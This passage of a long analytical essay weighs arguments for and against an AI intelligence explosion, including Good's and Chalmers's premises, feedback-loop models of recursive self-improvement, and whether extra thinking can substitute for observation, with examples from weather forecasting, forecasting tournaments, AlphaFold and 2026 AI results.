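Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect across ten island societies in the Pacific. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds for 8,000 people, while Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000. Ten societies are also a small sample. Among hunter-gatherers, Mark Collard and colleagues found that environmental risk predicted tool complexity better than population size did. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Collard and others added that the models assume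 people can find and copy the best craftsman in the whole population, and that this is often false.

An experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at keeping the complicated design. So group size can matter in the way Henrich says, though the archaeological evidence doesn't show that it usually did.

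### Was every intelligence explosion social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that each earlier "intelligence explosion" was the appearance of a new social unit that thinks, not an upgrade to individual brains. Primate intelligence, they say, increased with the size of the group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, as part of a system they describe as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

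The first step, which comes from Robin Dunbar, doesn't fit the theory. He found that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. If group life favored bigger brains, it upgraded individual brains. Dunbar's finding is also disputed. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The scribe is a better example, but Evans and colleagues offer him as an illustration and don't measure what the grain system could do.

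They expect AI to continue the sequence, with billions of people and even more AI agents forming something that grows like a city rather than a single giant mind. As evidence they cite their own finding that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason by staging arguments between different points of view, and that strengthening this habit improves accuracy. This shows that arguing helps a model reason, but not that it needs others to argue with, since one network produces all the points of view. They also mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which *Autoreflection* (2026) calls "a uniquely messy corpus".

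If groups can be intelligent, the intelligence view might explain more of history than it seemed to. Suppose nine clerks each hold one of the nine weak readings from the earlier example. By voting, they raise their chance of being right from 60% to 73%. Voting extends the group's intelligence, because the group draws a better conclusion from information it already had. But it extends each clerk's perception, because the other eight readings are new information to that clerk. The gain depends on the readings having independent errors. If all nine clerks had copied the same reading, they would still be right only 60% of the time.

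Attributing intelligence to the group therefore helps the view only if someone can measure a group's intelligence apart from its success. Otherwise every society that prospers will count as intelligent. Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure group intelligence in 2010 with 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and the members' own test scores predicted group performance only weakly. A later study by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual scores explained most of the difference between groups. Nobody has applied such a test to Sumer or eighteenth-century Britain.

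If Henrich is right that larger populations could keep and improve more skills, farming may have made societies more intelligent by feeding more people. But the extra food would have come before the gain in intelligence, so even a good measure of intelligence would not show intelligence coming first.

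## How does the intelligence-explosion argument work?

The intelligence-explosion argument describes a loop in which machines that are good at thinking build machines that are better at it. People have improved their crops, engines and books many times, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains. The loop might also run much faster than earlier changes. If farming made societies more intelligent, it did so by feeding more children, who then took fifteen or twenty years to grow up.

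### Good's paragraph

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

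A machine defined as better than everyone at everything must also be better than anyone at designing machines, but the definition doesn't show that anybody can build it. The machine could also outperform any one person without outperforming the thousands of people who would have built it, with their tools and decades of results. A defender can reply that its owners could run thousands of copies. It is harder to show that each machine would improve on the last by enough to produce an explosion. If the improvements shrink, later machines may never be much more intelligent than the first.

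### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the argument out more carefully. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
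3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less than Good did. Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead.

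Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The argument from evolution is better evidence that such intelligence is possible than of when it will come, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to work with. Some philosophers doubt that a machine could really understand anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behavior, since a machine that acts superintelligent would change the world whether or not it understands anything.

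The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, so he thinks an AI made by machine learning would soon lead to AI+.

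The third premise is Good's explosion. Chalmers traces it to the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th improvement. If a 10% gain instead leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off only about 21% above where it began.

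Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still finds the thesis plausible. He compares Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Turing also had the work of earlier mathematicians and engineers, and designing a computer is not the same as designing something more intelligent than Turing. Chalmers expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will most likely be motivation, because people, or the machines themselves, may decide not to build the next generation.

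### The feedback in numbers

A simple equation for the feedback is

dI/dt = k × I^r

where I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures the strength of the feedback: when I rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about r%. The table starts with I at 1 and k at 0.1 per year, so that in all three cases intelligence is at first rising by 10% a year.

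| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 19.4 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is below 1, doublings take longer and longer, and growth is slower than exponential. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, doublings speed up so much that the equation reaches infinity within a finite time, which is 20 years for r = 1.5. No physical quantity can become infinite, so r would have to fall at some point, but the equation could still describe the years before that.

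Chalmers's thesis gives only exponential growth (r = 1) if every generation takes equally long to build. With one generation a year and a 10% gain each time, intelligence takes 49 years to increase a hundredfold. Growth fast enough to be called an "explosion" requires generations that are very short or get shorter.

They would get shorter if the machines also became faster. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion and treats it as a separate argument. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total. If the speed rises smoothly, this is the equation with r = 2. The argument assumes that the designers never have to wait for anything slower, such as a chip factory.

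### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats an intelligence explosion as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power or better algorithms, which let it think better. The question is how much thinking ability it gains for the thinking it puts in. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942.

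In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons for each old one is called k (not the k in the feedback equation). If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. It grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay, and without them k would have been slightly below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

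A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, which corresponds to r = 1 in the equation. The size of k and the delay set the pace. A loop can therefore be self-sustaining, and even disastrously fast, without being runaway in the mathematical sense.

Yudkowsky describes three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more thought than the last. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back the logarithm of 1,000, about 6.91 units, and reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the growth of a world economy that has grown roughly exponentially for decades, but no single machine matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself by rewriting its own software or getting more computers, before anyone has time to build a new factory.

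His first argument for the explosion is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve. He admits in a footnote that this is very oversimplified, and it is weak evidence about software, since evolution and programmers search for improvements in different ways. His better argument is that all the growth that followed agriculture, science and computers happened while no one could use the gains to make brains bigger or faster. An economy whose thinkers can improve themselves could therefore grow faster than the historical record suggests, though this doesn't show by how much.

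### Software, chips and factories

How long each cycle takes matters as much for AI as it did for Fermi. If every cycle returns 10% more than went into it, output doubles after a little over seven cycles. That takes about seven months if a cycle lasts a month, and about 22 years if it lasts three years.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, distinguished three feedback loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and the better AI runs on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which factories then have to make. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories. Hadshar and Davidson also described an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots. Only the software loop needs no new physical production,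 so it could run fastest. The others start more slowly but could continue after the software loop ran out of improvements.

Whether the software loop can run away depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Suppose that doubling the total research done so far produces s doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and that software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Together, these assumptions give the feedback equation with r = 2 − 1/s. If s is 1, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If s is 1.2, r is about 1.17 and growth runs away. If s is 0.5, r is zero and the software improves by the same amount every year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that estimates from past research allow for s below 1 but give a good chance that it is higher. It also cites Davidson's March 2025 estimate that the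 loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and could fit as many as ten.

The calculation counts only the researchers, but AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI labor and computing power are complements, a million AI researchers without enough chips would achieve little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how far one can replace the other, using data from four AI companies. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that assumed experiments must grow along with the largest models. With data from so few companies, the degree to which AI labor can replace computing power, which is the most important number in the software loop, is still very uncertain.

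Experiments might also bring in new observations. By the earlier test, most software experiments count as inference, because the code, starting data and random numbers determine the result of a training run, even though nobody knows that result until a computer has worked it out. A lab can therefore learn a great deal about its algorithms without measuring anything outside the building. It gets new information when it tries a model on real users or collects fresh data. Chip designers have to test actual chips. Drug developers have to test a new drug in living cells and then in patients, who take time to respond, and physicists need an accelerator to test a theory about an undiscovered particle. A software explosion could leave these delays as they are, and how far better thinking can get around them is a separate question.

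### Is the loop already running?

By 2026 there was some evidence about actual AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI progress as a network of feedback loops. The strength of a loop depends on the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% better AI makes researchers 4% more productive, and that 10% more productive researchers improve AI 8% more. The elasticities are then 0.4 and 0.8, and their product is 0.32, so a 10% gain leads to a further gain of 3.2%, then about 1%, and soon fades. Using existing data, they estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", so it isn't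 a reliable guide to how close the threshold is.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models the whole research system instead of one machine improving itself. It uses three quantities: how much of each gain returns as better research, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long the return takes. Much of a potential gain may be lost during the full development process. For example, a program that writes code ten times faster hardly speeds up a project whose code spends most of its time waiting for review.

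Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, the increase is large for six months. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

The two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). AI would have to remove half the work to double the pace this way. The calculation could understate the effect, because AI may also do useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also overstate the effect, because supervising AI takes time and people probably hand over the easy tasks first.

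### Is there one thing that grows?

The feedback equation treats intelligence as a single quantity, I, and Good's paragraph assumes that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Kelly (2017) disputes this in *The AI Cargo Cult*, arguing that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it's poor at most other things. Kelly thinks that minds combine many kinds of thinking, each with its own limits, so AI will bring a variety of minds that differ from ours and don't simply surpass them. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialized ones at everything.

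The trade-off is real when resources are fixed, but an AI developer can often add more, just as a large workshop can have both a better lathe and a better saw than a small one. Kelly also wrote that there was no evidence of machine intelligence growing exponentially. That was fair in 2017, but the claim now needs new evidence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the objection further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment. There is no natural way to list or weight all possible goals and environments, so any overall score is partly arbitrary. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally reasonable one will give a very different score. They expect AI to be "strange", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, with occasional mistakes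 that few people would make. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale to plot it on.

Their argument makes many, but not all, comparisons meaningless. Suppose one system scores 9 on each of two tasks and another scores 5 on each. The first is ahead under any weighting. If its scores were 9 and 2, it would win with equal weights but lose if the second task counted double. Blackwell's ranking of experiments leaves some pairs unordered in the same way. People usually define superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, so the definition needs no overall score. But the curve that is supposed to lead to superintelligence does need one, and its shape depends on which score we choose. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years look like exponential growth, but their logarithms rise in a straight line.

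Chalmers anticipated the difficulty and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires an ability, G, that grows when systems use it to build their successors. Large enough increases in G must also produce increases in some other ability, H, that people care about. For example, G might be programming skill and H might be some kind of reasoning. This version avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, because researchers can measure programming skill without measuring everything.

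Much of the evidence the argument needs is missing. A system could become extraordinarily good at programming but remain mediocre at medicine or diplomacy, which would make the explosion narrower than I. J. Good imagined. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that AI might get better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at other valuable work. A system might even fail to improve itself for long if building a successor also takes abilities in which it lags, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. This unevenness, or strange intelligence, is therefore a bigger problem for the argument if one weak ability can hold up self-improvement than if it only makes the final machine hard to score.

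Another objection is that machines may far outperform people without being superintelligent, because they would think in the same ways, only with faster processors, more memory and instant copying. The argument is that every thinking system uses the same eight modes of dealing with constraints such as scarce resources and missing information, so a machine that had perfected all eight could improve no further. This depends on the list being complete, which is defended partly on the weak ground that a ninth mode is hard to imagine. Even a complete list wouldn't prevent an explosion, because the feedback equation doesn't distinguish new kinds of thinking from old kinds done faster. The objection also allows for a machine improving itself very rapidly before it reaches the limit.

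## Can more thinking make up for missing observation?

A machine that redesigned itself in an afternoon would still have to start from what people had already measured. Its progress would depend on how much people have missed in those measurements and how many new ones it needed. In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky thinks people have missed almost everything the existing measurements could tell them, while Kelly thinks even a brilliant machine would soon have to wait for experiments.

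### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* is mostly a story about a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in an order aimed at the Earth. The changes, read as ones and zeros, fill a grid of about 4.2 million bits. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it encodes a cellular automaton. Another grid arrives every ten years. Over an immense time, people work out the senders' physics and psychology and then outwit them.

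Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts a limit, since a single bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But even so, thirty bits could pick out one possibility in a billion, and an uncompressed webcam image has millions of bits.

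Those bits help only if rival theories predict different values for them. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls about 2.2 centimetres. The machine can calculate only one figure for the acceleration from the three positions. Newton held that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's center. If it weakened with the cube instead, or not at all, the apple's position in the last frame would differ by less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. An apple dropped inside a rocket with its engine running would look the same too. By the data-processing inequality, more thinking about the frames cannot add the missing information.

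The machine might still rate simpler theories as more likely, but it would have done so before the apple fell. When two theories predict the images equally well, seeing the images doesn't change the odds between them. If Newton's theory seemed 100 times as likely as Einstein's beforehand, it should still seem 100 times as likely afterward.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist argues that apples could even mislead the machine. Under Newton's law, two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but the pull would move each by only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, less than a slight draft would. To a machine that knew nothing about planets, objects would seem not to attract each other. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction in 1798, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a case that kept out air currents.

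The physicist also asked readers to work out general relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both pictures were generated by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that deduced either law from the pictures would have been wrong about the simulated world they showed.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's law when both are written as equations, even though it is much harder to calculate with. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner considers every theory that a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. It would already have been considering general relativity before it saw an apple, so his claim is true of it, but the apple has little to do with why. Another reader replied that real apples depend on chemistry, so their existence is evidence about physics.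 This is a better defense, but the machine would have to know that the apple was real and then work out which simple laws lead to fruit.

Observation matters more in Yudkowsky's story than his moral suggests. The cleverest people on Earth spent ten years studying the first grid and couldn't decide between the two theories, but the first 128 bits of the second grid settled the question in about two minutes.

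### Physicists without a collider

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kelly predicts that not much will happen the day after a machine smarter than any person appears. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. The experiments take days, months or years because they can go no faster than the cells and animals being studied. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to check them against real cells and animals.

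Kelly goes too far when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without new measurements, and physicists that smart would presumably find something new in the data existing colliders have already produced. Kelly concedes elsewhere in the essay that a superior AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, and would ask questions no person would think of. His real objection is to the idea that the results would be instant, and someone who expects science to go ten times faster could agree with him.

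Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples is infected. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. A technician can instead mix drops from half the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the infected one, and repeat with that half. This takes ten tests, about 98% fewer. No amount of thinking can guarantee finding the infected sample with fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

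### A thousand times the thinking

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. If observation O and thinking T count equally, a standard formula for output is

Q = (½O^p + ½T^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of O × T. Suppose thinking rises from 1 to 1,000 while observation stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, p is −1 and output is 2/(1 + 1/1,000), or 1.998. If σ is 2, p is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 31.6)², or about 266.

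| Elasticity | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Thinking × 1,000 and observation × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 273 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite thinking could not raise output above 2, and almost all of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase. After that, doubling observation doubles output. With an elasticity of 2, doubling observation adds less than 3% to output. Kelly's argument fits the top row, and Yudkowsky's fits the bottom one. The blood samples fit no row exactly, because thinking is an excellent substitute for tests until only ten are left, and it can't replace any of those ten.

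*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an elasticity of 1 but gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. A thousandfold increase in thinking would multiply research effort by 1,000^0.7, or about 126. With the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could never grow more than about 3.3-fold. The elasticity therefore matters more than the weight, and its value if thinking became a thousand times as plentiful can't be inferred from today's spending.

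Nobody has measured the elasticity between thinking and observation in general. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated one for AI research, where the second input is computing power. They based it on how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their computing power per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 data points each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. In the version of their model where the inputs came out as good substitutes, the elasticity was 2.58.

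The version in which experiments must grow along with the largest models gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. In the formula above, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 330 with the higher estimate and leaves it unchanged with an elasticity of zero.

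Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company devoted to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The version with large experiments then assumes that the number of such experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make its estimate badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the 2.58 fell to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, and it would turn the 330-fold gain into a 16-fold one. In their model, if the elasticity is below 1, software can improve explosively only if new ideas get easier to find as the software gets better, which they consider implausible. Even a good estimate would not settle the question about observation, since running more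 computations is itself mostly inference.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Better AI does more work per chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI does an unlimited amount of everything it can do, and all the researchers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises fourfold if half the tasks remain and a hundredfold if a tenth remain. If some of the remaining tasks are measurements, a robot that can make them may be worth more than a further gain in reasoning.

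### How much is left to gain?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one input. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. For any task, he would ask how much being smarter helps, and over what period. He says a very intelligent machine could still be held back by missing data, the speed of the physical world, unpredictable systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, he says, already have more theories than data to choose between them. But intelligence can get around some of these limits over time, for example by designing a better accelerator or replacing a slow animal experiment with one in a dish.

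The formula can include this effect. If every tenfold increase in thinking also doubled observation, a thousandfold increase in thinking would multiply observation by eight. Output would then rise about 16-fold rather than twofold, even with an elasticity of 0.5.

Amodei thinks biology is a good candidate for such gains. He estimates that major discoveries, which come about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Many of them are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as microscopes and gene sequencing. He believes that many more talented researchers, including AI systems, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few people make a large share of them, the projects are often cheap, and many could have been made years earlier. Like Krauss, he considers only successes, and his company sells the kind of AI he recommends.

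His main example of delay is CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that people now use to edit genes. He says that people had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 biologists had noticed only some odd repeated sequences of DNA. They didn't show that these protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and they worked out the essential parts of the cutting mechanism in 2011 and 2012. Much of the 25 years therefore went into making discoveries through experiments. PCR would have been a better example, because most of its ingredients were available before it was invented.

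The AI researcher François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper bound because it is a conversion ratio, a measure of how well a mind turns information into skill. In his view, improving it is like making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He thinks individual people are close to the bound but not at it. Machines will also have more speed and memory, but he says people can get much of that benefit from external tools.

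The nine weak readings from the earlier example fit Chollet's description, because no method can do better than a careful clerk who counts them all. Factoring is different, because nobody knows how far today's methods are from the best possible one. Both problems probably have a limit on how well any method can do, but a person may be close to that limit in one and far from it in the other. Chollet has given no way to measure how close people are to the limit in biology or engineering.

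According to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, the investor Clifford Sosin thinks that reasoning fills the space between known facts. He thinks it can therefore go a long way in mathematics, programming and law, where the rules are consistent, but not in biology, materials or economies, where people have to test things. Law fits poorly in the first group, because many trials depend on what happened, which only witnesses or other evidence can establish. Sosin still expects AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's.

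Reasoning might go further than Sosin expects if, as the economics writer Noah Smith suggests, machines can use some regularities that are too complicated for people to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let computers converse. Language models then learned to do it from huge amounts of text, though nobody can write down what they learned. A team of people might not be able to do the same, because its members have to put each pattern into words to share it. Smith thinks economies, plasmas and turbulent air may have regularities of this kind.

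If he is right, existing records could contain much more than people have learned from them. But his example comes from a subject with trillions of recorded words. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and a machine that looks for very complicated patterns in a dozen cases will find many that are accidental. So for some of Smith's subjects, machines would first need much more observation.

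### Chaos and the weather

Some systems limit thinking and observation together. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every T days, the time until an initial error e grows to the largest tolerable error E is

t = T × log₂(E/e)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and the forecast becomes useless when they are a thousand times their original size. That takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would add only another 20 days. A better thinker with a perfect model but the old instruments would add no time, because the error comes from the measurements. Real forecasts fail sooner than this, partly because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

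Amodei says that even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict the paths of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* uses work on the "butterfly effect" to argue that AI won't be able to foresee world events. It also claims that the future is not determined, which confuses two separate problems. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the effect in equations in which the present completely determines the future. Their results are unpredictable because nobody can measure the present exactly.

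Better inference can still improve weather forecasts, within the limit that chaos sets. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of weather records, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. Both started from the same sort of data about the current weather, but GraphCast had extracted more from past observations than the equations people had written. This is the kind of gain in inference Smith has in mind.

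### Forecasting tournaments

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI can far outperform people at chess but at few real-world tasks, because much of the remaining error in most real-world tasks can't be eliminated. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

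Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given all public information. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, and one who says 70% will score 0.21. Perfect judgment therefore improves the score by only 0.01, and more thought about the same information cannot improve it further. But an unpublished poll might show that the chance is nearer 95%, and a forecaster who saw it could score better.

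In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested (lower is better). It expected language models to match superforecasters in about November 2026 if the trend continued. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of people at forecasting, so a tie would not falsify their prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* nevertheless counts it among those that events have already falsified or soon will. The strongest evidence against them would be machines that kept beating the best human teams by a wide margin while reading the same news.

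They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which looks less likely to hold. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, but it suggests that experienced professionals can be far below the limit of a skill without anyone noticing.

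### Proteins, polynomials and an enzyme

Both 2008 essays mention protein folding. In Yudkowsky's, humans solve the aliens' version of the problem, and Kelly's quotes with disbelief a scenario in which an AI solves it within hours. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. The sequence largely determines the shape, so a machine could in principle calculate the shape from the sequence using physics alone, much as it could factor a number.

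DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured, mostly by X-ray diffraction. The laboratories had deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven shapes. AlphaFold also compared the sequences of related proteins from many species, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

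A biologist who wants the shape of another ordinary protein can now often use AlphaFold instead of an X-ray machine. For that purpose, thinking has become a good substitute for observation, but only after half a century of measurement. AlphaFold is less reliable where the data bank is less help, for example with proteins that have no fixed shape. It therefore supports Amodei's account better than it supports either of the 2008 essays, and it is a reason not to use a single elasticity for a whole field.

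The mathematical results of 2026 required no new observations. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture concerns sets of polynomials that turn several input numbers into an equal number of outputs. According to the conjecture, the outputs determine the inputs if a certain quantity calculated from the polynomials' derivatives has the same non-zero value everywhere. A counterexample is a set of polynomials that meets this condition but gives the same outputs for two different sets of inputs. Finding one was very hard, but anyone patient enough can check it by calculation. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

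These are impressive gains in inference, and they are evidence against the view that people were already close to the limit in mathematics. But they provide little evidence about whether thinking can replace observation, because the statement of a mathematical problem determines its answer, just as a number determines its factors.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, crediting Claude alone would leave out observations that took years to collect. Claude could still have drawn a conclusion from them that the group had missed. Determining how much Claude added would require comparing its conclusions with those the group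 had already drawn from the same findings.

### Robots in the laboratory

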